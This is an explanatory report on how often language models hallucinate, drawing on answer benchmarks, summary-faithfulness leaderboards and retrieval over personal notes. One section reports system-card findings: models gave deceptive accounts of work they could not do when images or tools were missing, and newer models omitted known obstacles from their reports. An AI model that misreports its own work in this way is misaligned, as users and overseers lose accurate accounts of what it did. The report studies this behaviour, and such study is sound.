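The error rate per claim also understates how often an answer contains an error, because an answer usually contains several claims. If 30% of claims were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 17% of answers with five claims would have no errors. Errors probably cluster in practice, so the share would be higher.

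### Invented references and unsupported claims

Many people think of a hallucination as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. On research questions without search, 38.6% of Opus's claims and 28.1% of GPT-5.2's had a reference that the judge could not match to a real source. With search, these rates fell to 7.0% and 6.4%.

The remaining hallucinations cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. Subtracting the bad references from the total gives their share. With search, it fell from about 45% of claims to 23% for Opus. For GPT-5.2 it barely changed, from 47% to 46%, even though search nearly eliminated invented references. Readers are less likely to notice a claim that its source doesn't support than an invented reference, because the link works and the title looks right.

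Part of the explanation is that the models often hadn't read what they cited. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links in their search results. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between them.

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversation. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, much like the snowballing within a single answer. On research questions, they found that between 4% and 20% of the bad references in the first answer came back later, depending on the model. Opus 4.5, at the low end, repeated only 10 of 256, so repeated references are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The follow-up questions were also meant to be specific, which may have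 made them harder to answer. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, as broad requests to build something narrowed to fixing one function.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

To check the judge, two postgraduate students read ten answers to research questions and assessed about 120 claims. Each claim took them roughly five minutes because they first had to understand the papers. The judge agreed with their shared verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on the same questions, respectively. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content.

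The judge can be strict. It rejected one reference that a human accepted, because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also counts a claim as unsupported if any part of it goes beyond the source. In other cases it was too lenient. About one in eight of its verdicts on content is open to dispute, so a gap of two or three points between models means little, but a fall from 60% to 30% is far too big to come from the judge's mistakes.

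The choice of questions affects the measured hallucination rate much more than the choice of judge. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% without search on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers on well-documented topics. On HalluHard, which deliberately leans towards obscure material, GPT-5 in thinking mode had an average hallucination rate of 65%. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. With search, the same model answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly.

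Models seem more likely to guess about obscure items than about fictional ones. In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers and about ones the researchers had invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictional. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item leaves a few traces in the training text, just enough to lead a model to guess. This result fits poorly with the assumption behind *PhantomBench* that models treat non-existent concepts much like rare ones.

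### Have models improved?

Models have clearly improved on AA-Omniscience. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, just 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, higher than all but three of the 36 models tested. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement, stated that the other 33 were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. A year later, the best net score was 54.

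The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the company has since changed the questions and the grading model. Removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the switch to a new grading model in August 2026, along with other changes, moved most models by less than a point on its overall index.

Models sometimes invent software packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. An attacker can then register the invented name and fill the package with malware for the next person who follows the model's advice. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

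*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model among them (anyone can download its parameters), had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has gone, at least for leading models. But the best of the five, at 3.63%, was no better than the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59%.

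GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned, 5.0%, but the lowest per response, 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper put the range at 4.6% to 6.1%, but the test had wrongly counted some valid names as errors. The rates fell by about a fifth when Churilov checked the names against the live registries and stopped counting correct code that refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. The 2024 figures may well include similar false positives, in which case the comparison overstates how much the newer models have improved.

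It isn't clear why one measure improved so much and the other didn't. It may be partly because the five models in Churilov's study are older than the current leaders on AA-Omniscience, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money. The AA-Omniscience prompt also includes an instruction to decline when unsure, which people asking for code usually leave out. If the instruction explains the difference, models have improved more at admitting ignorance when told to than when not.

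### Why these rates don't measure work on a supplied text

AA-Omniscience gives models no documents, so it doesn't test the case where the answer is in the prompt. Figures such as 69% or 60% therefore don't show that language models are no use for notes and documents.

HalluHard comes closer to testing work from a supplied document when search is on, because the model can find a source before it answers. But the model has to choose from the whole web, often can't open what it finds, and answers questions that the researchers picked for their difficulty. Supplying a document removes the first two problems. Fan and colleagues treat faithfulness to a supplied text as a separate problem, which they think depends heavily on how well a model follows the instruction to use only that text. They also found that models misdescribe real sources. A model that has the full text could conceivably do the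 same, so summaries still need careful testing.

Package names and tags are both short labels that can be checked against a list, but the models in Churilov's test had no list to choose from. When tags come from a controlled vocabulary, the error to worry about is a permitted tag on the wrong document, which the package test doesn't measure.

None of the three tests counts omissions either. A model that left the most important decision out of a summary would lose no points, so the tests' rates could understate how unreliable summaries are as well as overstate it.

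What a model remembers can still affect how it handles documents. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Personal notes are full of abbreviations like that, and many appear only in the notes.

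## How often do summaries misstate the text they summarise?

To measure faithfulness, a tester gives a model a document and checks the output against that document alone. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software to businesses, has run a widely used test of this kind since 2023. Its public leaderboard ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the document doesn't support.

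### How the leaderboard works

Each model gets an article and is told to summarise it in at most 20% of the article's length, using only the information in the passage and making no inferences. If it can't summarise the text, it is told to return a fixed sentence instead.

A second program, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly invented.

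Refusals don't count towards the rate, so a model could improve its score by refusing to summarise difficult articles. For this reason, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised. Its launch chart of the best 25 models included only those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

The current version, from late 2025, replaced a set of 1,000 mostly short articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. The articles cover fields such as law, medicine, sport and finance. The company keeps them private and classes about half of them as complex. One simple example is a journalist's account of having panic attacks, and one complex example is a page from an electronics manual about which pins control how a chip starts up.

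At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Someone who summarised 50 such articles could expect one or two faulty summaries from Flash-Lite and about seven from Gemini 3 Pro. These figures date from late 2025 and may be too high for today's best models, as developers have released newer ones since.

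### Reasoning models and long documents

Surprisingly, a small, cheap model did better than some of the strongest ones available. The models above 10% can all reason at length before they answer, and they may do worse because they add conclusions drawn from the article to the summary, which the instruction forbids.

HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gives some support to this idea. It scores 37 models separately on factual errors and faithfulness errors, with higher scores for fewer errors. Four of the models appear both with and without a "thinking" mode. Thinking raised the factual scores of Claude 4 Opus, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Qwen 3, and lowered Grok 3's. It lowered three of the four models' faithfulness scores and left the other unchanged.

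However, the drops were only 4 to 8 points. All 37 faithfulness scores are multiples of four, which would fit a test with 25 items, so a 4-point drop may come from a single answer.

Vectara found that hallucination rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and tended to rise with article length. The rise may be partly because longer articles get longer summaries. Under the 20% limit, a 500-word article allows a 100-word summary, while a 10,000-word article allows a 2,000-word summary, which has many more opportunities for error. The trend therefore doesn't show that models make more errors per sentence when they summarise long documents. A page of lecture notes is probably among the easier texts to summarise accurately, and a technical manual or a long contract among the harder ones.

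### How reliable is the detector?

Vectara sells access to HHEM and to a second product that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of the post that announced the new leaderboard. It has a commercial interest in people thinking hallucination is common, but its staff have also helped publish some of the best evidence that detectors like theirs make mistakes.

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark the errors in summaries by ten models. They chose articles from the original leaderboard whose summaries had often led five automatic detectors to disagree, since people aren't needed to find errors that every detector catches. Some of the articles had been designed to cause errors, such as a passage that combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

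None of the 12 detectors scored above 58% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of faithful ones that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. Selecting cases on which detectors disagreed was bound to lower their scores, so the result doesn't mean that they are useless on ordinary summaries.

The specialists found the job hard too. In the first round, when they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement reached 0.75 for the clear cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 when borderline cases had their own category.

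*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested hallucination detectors on four collections of human-labelled summaries, including FaithBench. The free version of HHEM averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy when it judged whole summaries. The best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4%.

The current leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which seems to be much better than the free version. Vectara ran both on summaries that people had found to contain hallucinations, which a good detector should score near 0. The commercial version's median score was at most 0.063 in every part of the data, while the free version's was at least 0.643, so the free version passed the typical hallucinated summary as faithful.

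According to Tamber and colleagues, the original leaderboard used the free version of the detector. This makes the old and new rates harder to compare. Vectara attributes the new leaderboard's higher rates to longer and harder articles, but a detector that misses fewer errors would also have raised them.

False alarms probably don't account for much of the lowest scores. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of faithful summaries, even a perfect model would have a measured rate of 10%, but Flash-Lite's was 3.3%. This reasoning applies only to summaries written like Flash-Lite's, since the detector might wrongly flag more summaries in a different style. It also doesn't limit how many errors the detector could miss.

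Tamber and colleagues propose a better judge, FaithJudge, a language model that checks a summary using other summaries of the same article on which people have marked the errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84% balanced accuracy on the FaithBench cases. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear, unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones. People must first annotate summaries of each article, so the method can rank models but can't check a new summary of somebody's own notes.

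Judging summaries more accurately changes how models rank. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the original leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order to the human labels, compared with six for FaithJudge. A lead of a point or two on a leaderboard is therefore not a good reason to choose one model over another. The broader finding, that models of late 2025 misstated something in a few percent to about 15% of their summaries, is more reliable, though it still depends on one company's detector.

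### Harmless additions and sound inferences

Some unsupported statements are harmless, so Bao and colleagues divided hallucinations into three groups. They used "benign" for statements that the article doesn't support but a reader would accept or welcome, "questionable" for those on which reasonable people could disagree, and "unwanted" for the rest.

The ranking of models can change depending on which labels count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries of these difficult articles, the fourth-lowest share of the ten models. When questionable and benign hallucinations are also counted, its share rises to 84% and it drops to joint seventh, because it added true background more often than most of the other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rises from 44% to 62%, but it moves from second-lowest to lowest.

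Even so, most summaries with errors had something worse than a benign addition. In the version of the data that Tamber and colleagues used, annotators marked errors in 547 of 750 summaries. The worst error was benign in 84 of them, questionable in 67 and unwanted in 396.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) that strict grading is especially misleading in medicine. They had one language model write clinical notes from 100 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a second model check the notes under two sets of rules. The strict rules counted any claim not stated in the conversation as a hallucination. The looser rules allowed paraphrases, medical synonyms and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, and let the checking model look up terms in medical reference sources.

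The mean hallucination rate, apparently the share of claims in each note that were hallucinated, was 35.2% under the strict rules and 9.1% under the looser ones. Human annotators put it at 10.4%. Many of the strict judge's rejections were plainly wrong. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril.

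Other cases that the looser judge accepted are harder to defend. One note recorded that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress", which the doctor never said. Vachhani and colleagues justify this as a standard phrase for a walking patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also included a possible referral to a specialist because medical guidelines would suggest one. The referral may be good medicine, but the doctor hadn't mentioned it, so the note doesn't accurately record what the doctor decided.

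The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper compares only the totals, and two graders can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same ones. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells voice software to clinicians, so their commercial interest is the opposite of Vectara's.

A person summarising their own notes can decide how much inference to allow. It is useful for a model to expand "mtg w/ J re: budget" into a full sentence, but risky for it to add a reason for the meeting, because six months later they may not remember whether the reason came from the note or the model.

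### Errors per claim and errors per summary

Vectara's rates are per summary, while the medical rates seem to be per claim, so the same model could look excellent on one measure and unreliable on the other.

If 1% of a model's claims were wrong and errors fell at random, a summary with ten claims would have a 90.4% chance (0.99^10) of being entirely correct, so 9.6% of such summaries would contain at least one error. That share would rise to 18.2% for summaries with 20 claims and 26% for those with 30.

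> share of summaries with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims in a summary. The formula also works backwards. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries had ten claims each, a rate of 13.6% per summary would mean that about 1.5% of its claims were wrong. For Flash-Lite, 3.3% per summary would mean about 0.3% of claims, or one in 300.

Errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, so the share of summaries with at least one error is probably lower than it would be if errors were spread evenly. If each summary made ten claims and 1% of all claims were wrong, that share could range from 1%, if every claim in the faulty summaries were wrong, to 10%, if no summary had more than one error.

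The error rate per claim is the better guide for someone who wants one figure from a summary. Someone who forwards the whole summary to colleagues is responsible for every sentence in it, so the error rate per summary is more useful to them.

### The same models with and without a document

In December 2025, Google researchers published a set of tests that try the same models on different sources of information. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report separate scores for short questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search engine, and requests about a supplied document. A fourth test uses images. These are the results for six of the 15 models:

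| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's worse result with a document is not directly comparable to its result without one, because the two columns measure different things. A typical memory question asks for one fact, such as the boiling point of triphosgene or the name of the harmonica player on the theme from *The Rockford Files*. A document request calls for a long answer, such as a summary or an explanation, and the whole response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or is too vague to be useful.

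If Gemini 3 Pro wrote responses with ten independent facts and got each fact right 76.4% of the time, only about 7% of its responses would be free of errors. When it was given a document, 69% of its responses passed. That corresponds to an error rate of about 3.6% per claim if each response makes ten claims, or about 1.8% if each makes 20.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the document, because the researchers used unusually hard memory questions, keeping only those that five other models had all got wrong. Still, nothing in the table suggests that giving a model a document makes it less accurate.

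Answering from memory and working faithfully from a document are partly separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but five points lower with a document. GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of the memory questions correctly, yet its responses to 58% of the document requests passed. o3 did far better than GPT-5 mini on the memory questions but much worse on the document requests. A ranking of how much models know is therefore an unreliable guide for someone choosing a model to work with their notes.

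In HKU Business School's table, all 37 models scored higher on faithfulness than on factual accuracy. Scores also depend heavily on the test, since o3 had a perfect faithfulness score in that table but the second-lowest document score of the 15 models in FACTS.

The FACTS document scores may be too low. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge whether each response is supported by the document, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared these judges with human raters on 320 responses. Their figures imply that the human raters failed 68 responses, Gemini failed 75 and GPT-5 failed 115. Of the 68 responses that the human raters failed, GPT-5 also failed 46 and Gemini failed 33. GPT-5 failed another 69 that the human raters had accepted.

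The human raters passed 79% of those responses, while the two judges would have given them an average score of 70%. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the human raters more often than either judge did, but it would have found no errors. If the judges are equally strict on the leaderboard, the best models' true scores are several points higher than the table shows.

### What these tests leave out

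A useless summary can get a perfect score on Vectara's leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how useful a summary is, and that a program that copied parts of an article would avoid hallucinations. The short summary of the Paris note would also count as free of hallucinations, even though it left out the refund rule and the plan to wait for Ana.

Cheng and colleagues guard against the worst cases by failing responses that don't properly answer the request. One of their examples is a summary that should explain why a company's revenue fell but says only that the company "faced challenges in Q3". But a summary that gave four of five reasons and left out the most important one would probably pass.

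Their image test checks properly for omissions. People first list the essential facts for each question, and the judge then checks whether the answer includes them and whether it contradicts anything. The document test has no such list. In the image test, Gemini 3 Pro covered enough of the essential facts in 68% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57%. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 58% and 65%. A leaderboard that counted only contradictions would have ranked GPT-5.1 higher, but Gemini did slightly better when an answer had to pass both checks.

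Some errors are hard to catch because they look like paraphrase. The sample note in Vachhani and colleagues' paper has several such errors. The patient said the pain "sometimes" woke him at night, but the note uses "frequently". He said he had smoked for about 15 years but didn't mention how much, and the note gives him a "15 pack-year history", which is equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years. The doctor wanted tests before reaching a conclusion, but the assessment lists peptic ulcer disease without "possible" or "suspected".

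Each of these changes makes the note more definite than the conversation was. A related error is attribution drift, in which a model restates someone's claim as fact. If a student's notes read "Dr Osei thinks the dating is wrong" and the summary reads "the dating is wrong", the summary's words all come from the notes, but it omits that this was one lecturer's opinion.

Summaries can misstate research by overgeneralising. One FACTS request concerns a study at Foch Hospital in France, which compared pregnancy outcomes in women aged 40 or over with those in women aged 25 to 35. Summarising it as "Pregnancy after 40 causes complications" would turn a correlation into a cause and extend a finding about one hospital's patients to women in general. A strict judge should mark that summary as unsupported, but a lenient one could accept it as a fair condensation, and an overall hallucination rate doesn't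 show how many such errors were missed.

People also drop hedges and leave things out when they summarise, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Neither Vectara's leaderboard nor FACTS includes human summaries of the same documents, graded the same way. The medical study's 10.4% is the rate at which human annotators found errors in the model's notes, and the study didn't grade any notes by doctors, so it doesn't provide a human error rate either. However, Vachhani and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Van Veen and others, which concluded that language models adapted to summarising clinical text can outperform human experts.

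## How does retrieval from a user's own documents work, and where does it fail?

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model answer from a collection too large to fit in its prompt. Meta AI introduced the method in 2020 (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The model receives only the passages that a search selects, so its answer can be wrong even if it interprets those passages perfectly.

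Suppose somebody asks "When does my lease end?" and has four invented notes:

| File | Text |
|---|---|
| Flat contract (signed March 2025) | "The tenancy begins on 1 April 2025 and ends on 31 March 2027." |
| Phone calls (October 2026) | "Rang Mrs Lindqvist. Happy for us to stay till the end of September. She'll send something to sign." |
| Car (June 2025) | "The lease on the Renault ends on 14 June 2028." |
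| Moving list (no date) | "Two months' notice. Get the deposit back. Ask about the piano." |

A good answer needs two of these notes, which conflict. The contract for the flat ends on 31 March 2027. The landlady has since agreed to September, but nothing in the notes shows that anyone has signed an extension.

### From the files to an answer

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text from the files and splits it into passages. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model and usually much smaller, converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the user asks a question, the same model converts it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors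 are closest.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

> similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Real vectors often have more than a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show how it works. Say the question becomes (0.6, 0.8), the contract (0.8, 0.6), the car note (0.28, 0.96), the phone note (0.96, 0.28) and the moving list (1, 0). These vectors all have a length of 1, so the contract scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The car note scores 0.94, the phone note 0.80 and the moving list 0.60. If the software passes on only the top two, the model will read about the flat and the Renault and never see that the landlady agreed to September.

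Keyword search makes different mistakes. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by which of the question's words it contains, and rarer words count for more. It would probably rank the car note first, because no other note contains the word "lease". Some systems combine both kinds of search.

Many systems also add a reranking step, in which a slower model processes the question together with each of the top few dozen passages and reorders them. A reranker could rank "stay till the end of September" highly for a question about a lease, but it can't help if the first search missed the phone note.

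The software then puts the best passages in the prompt with the question, usually adding their file names and an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them. In this basic version, the language model takes no part in the search. Weber distinguishes this version from "agentic" retrieval, in which the model decides what to look for and can search again. After reading the contract, such a model might search for "extension" or "landlady" and find the phone call.

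### Putting everything in the prompt

A user with four short notes doesn't need retrieval, because they can all be pasted into the prompt. Today's context windows hold far more than that. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models accept up to 922,000 tokens of input, or roughly 700,000 words. Developers pay $8 per million input tokens for the larger model, Astra, and $2 for Sol. With Astra, filling the window would cost about $7.40 per question, while five retrieved passages of 500 tokens each would cost two cents. The gap narrows if someone asks many questions about the same files, because Astra's price for recently stored input is $0.40 per million tokens, or 37 cents for a full window.

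If all the documents are in the prompt, no passage is left out and each one keeps its context. Models have also become good at finding details in long texts. AI News reported that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, was almost perfect on some versions of a test of finding several items scattered through a long document. But summarising a long text correctly is harder than finding a detail in it, and the error rates Vectara reported for summaries tended to rise with article length. A long prompt also doesn't resolve the conflict between the contract and the phone call.

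Some collections are too big to fit in a model's context window. In *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, Hattori (2026) searched a chat history of about 14 million characters, including timestamps and some repetition, which is many times what GPT-6.2 can take in. A long working session can also fill the window. Software then typically summarises the earlier part to make room. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that each summary can leave out details, and it introduced a way for Astra to keep notes during long sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

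For a few dozen notes, pasting them all into the prompt is usually safer than retrieval. Retrieval becomes worthwhile when the collection is too large to paste in or when processing all of it for every question gets expensive.

### Files the model never read

A scanned contract may be only an image, with no text for the software to extract. The user sees the file in the list and assumes the model has read it. Because the search can't match text in the scan, it returns the car note as the best match, and the model may answer "14 June 2028". In an ordinary chat without retrieval, the model may describe an attachment that failed to upload.

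OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test similar to the failed upload. OpenAI removed all the images from a benchmark of questions about charts and counted the responses it classed as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. When OpenAI deliberately broke the models' web browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%.

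The newer model did better at least partly because OpenAI had trained it on tasks it could not complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting this. That supports the view of Kalai and colleagues that models guess because training rewards guessing. But the improvement carried over only weakly to a broader test of questions that have no proper answer, or too little information for one. On that test, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

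The problem has persisted. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The summary in OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". These results concern longer jobs that a model carries out by itself, such as "go through my folder and list every deadline". If one file won't open and the model doesn't mention it, the list will still look complete.

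### Passages the search misses

Hattori's study is unusual in testing search on one person's real private messages, 358,896 of them from the messaging app LINE. Software split each conversation at gaps of more than three hours, then split the resulting segments into overlapping passages of up to 42 messages, for a total of 22,329 passages. Hattori used NotebookLM to propose questions about the passages, checked the questions and their supporting passages by hand, and kept 100.

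The main measure was the average share of each question's directly supporting passages that appeared in the top five search results. A keyword search of the original messages averaged 43%. The best method, which combined keyword and vector search and added an AI-written summary to each passage, averaged 70%.

Even with that method, the top five passages included no direct support for the answer to 22 of the 100 questions. The search failed on 6 of the 34 questions about a particular person, event or thing, and on 8 of the 49 about the circumstances of something, such as how people had arranged a meeting. It failed on 8 of the 17 that required evidence from several conversations, such as what role somebody had played in a project over time. "When does my lease end?" is the third kind of question because of the phone call, although it sounds like the first.

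Returning more passages helps somewhat. When a slightly weaker search returned five passages, nine of the 17 questions that drew on several conversations failed. Seven failed with ten passages, and five failed with 20. Reranking might help more, because 94% of the supporting passages were among the few hundred candidates that the best method considered before choosing its top five.

The 22% failure rate may be too low, because Hattori tried 126 set-ups on the same 100 questions and reported the best one. It may also be too high, because useful passages that Hattori hadn't reviewed didn't count as successes, and the keyword method ignored most words written in hiragana, a Japanese script. Messages are probably harder to search than reports or lecture notes. The study didn't generate answers, so it can't show how often a missed passage leads to a false answer.

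Brown and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used retrieval to extract data from the papers in their review. They warned that the retrieved passages might lack key data, so the extracted data needed careful cross-checking.

### Passages without their context

A passage can lose its meaning when software cuts it out of its file, as the phone note shows. "Happy for us to stay till the end of September" doesn't give a year or identify Mrs Lindqvist as the landlady. If the date is in a heading at the top of the file, it may end up in another passage. Hattori gives a similar example of a made-up chat, where one person asks "What time tomorrow?" and the other replies "Around 6 p.m." Without the date of the messages, nobody can tell which day they mean.

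A bad split can also separate the two halves of a fact. If one passage of the contract stops after "begins on 1 April 2025", the model has a start date but no end date.

Developers can reduce the problem by attaching the file name, the date or a short summary to each passage. In Hattori's study, keyword search found 58% of the supporting passages when each passage came with a summary, and 43% when it searched the messages alone. The added context may not explain the whole difference, because the summaries also gave the search more words to match. The summaries also add a risk of error. A language model wrote all 22,329 of them, and Hattori didn't check how many contained errors or left out something important.

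### Old and conflicting notes

Similarity search doesn't account for whether a note is still true. The contract remains the best match for a question about the lease even after the lease has been extended. If the model receives both the contract and a later note about an extension, it can report the conflict, prefer the newer note, or prefer the signed contract. The right choice depends on facts that may not be in the files, such as whether the landlady's word on the phone is binding, so the best answer gives both dates and their sources.

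Some products try to avoid the problem by writing their own notes about the user and revising them as things change. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, tested six such memory systems on long conversations between a chatbot and 20 invented users, whose jobs, health and tastes changed over the years. Each system had to extract facts from the conversation, update them when they changed, and supply them when a question came up. GPT-4o wrote the answers from what the systems supplied, and also did the grading. These are the results for the shorter of two sets of conversations:

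| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |

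The systems usually failed to make an update at all, and rarely made a wrong one. Chen and colleagues explain that a system can't revise a fact it never stored. In one of their examples, a user mentions a promotion to Senior Researcher, but the system gives "Lead Research Scientist" when asked for her job title.

A system that stores more facts can also store more false ones. The researchers had the chatbot make some false remarks about the user, which the user neither confirmed nor denied. Memobase, which stored the fewest facts, kept 81% of these remarks out of its memory, while MemOS kept out only 45%. The systems differed more on the longer conversations, which were padded with irrelevant exchanges. Mem0 stored just 3% of the facts in them, while MemOS stored 82%.

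Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so MemOS's lead over the other systems warrants some caution. GPT-4o is also an old model now. A newer one would probably give fewer wrong answers from the same entries, but it still couldn't supply a fact that the memory system had dropped.

These rates don't apply to a notebook that searches the user's own files, because the text stays as the user wrote it. This is a reason to keep the files even when a product has a memory feature. A memory system that replaced "31 March 2027" with "end of September" would have deleted the only date in a signed document.

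### Gaps and additions

A search always returns something, even when nothing in the collection answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) therefore distinguishes passages that are merely about the right subject from passages that contain enough information to answer the question. For example, if a user asks when the lease on their flat ends, the search might return a list of things to do before moving in, which is about the right flat but doesn't give the date. The paper uses language models to judge whether a set of passages is sufficient, and classifies each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. This makes it possible to tell whether the search or the model failed.

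If the retrieved passages don't fully answer a question, a model may fill the gap with what it learned in training. For example, if the only retrieved text about a lease is "begins on 1 April 2025", the model might answer that the lease ends on 31 March 2026, because many leases last a year. The answer could cite the contract, which does contain the start date. Software can guard against this by first checking whether the passages are sufficient and declining to answer if they aren't, although a model that does the checking can also make mistakes.

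Even when the passages are sufficient, the answer can go beyond them. "Your lease has been extended to 30 September 2027" is an overstatement if the passages record only a friendly phone call about an extension. Adding that the user should give notice by the end of July also goes too far if the two months on the moving list refer to something else. Tests of faithfulness to a supplied document, such as FACTS, measure this kind of error, but mostly in long responses, which leave more room for it than a one-line answer about a date.

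### How the errors combine

A simple calculation shows how much each weakness contributes. Let p be the share of questions for which the search finds what the model needs. Let e be the share of wrong answers when it does, and f the share when it doesn't. Then

> share of wrong answers = p × e + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the search succeeds for 90% of questions, and the model answers 5% of those incorrectly. When the search fails, suppose the model gives a false answer 40% of the time and otherwise declines to answer. It then answers 85.5% of all questions correctly, declines 6%, and gets 8.5% wrong (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40). Nearly half of the wrong answers come from failed searches, although only 10% of searches fail.

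These inputs are illustrative, but 40% is a plausible value for f. In OpenAI's test of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 failed to decline 47% of the questions it should have declined. In HaluMem, 41% to 49% of the questions that did not get a right answer got a wrong one, although some of those errors had other causes.

The table shows the effect of halving one of the three weaknesses, starting from a search success rate of either 90% or 78% (the rate Hattori's best method achieved).

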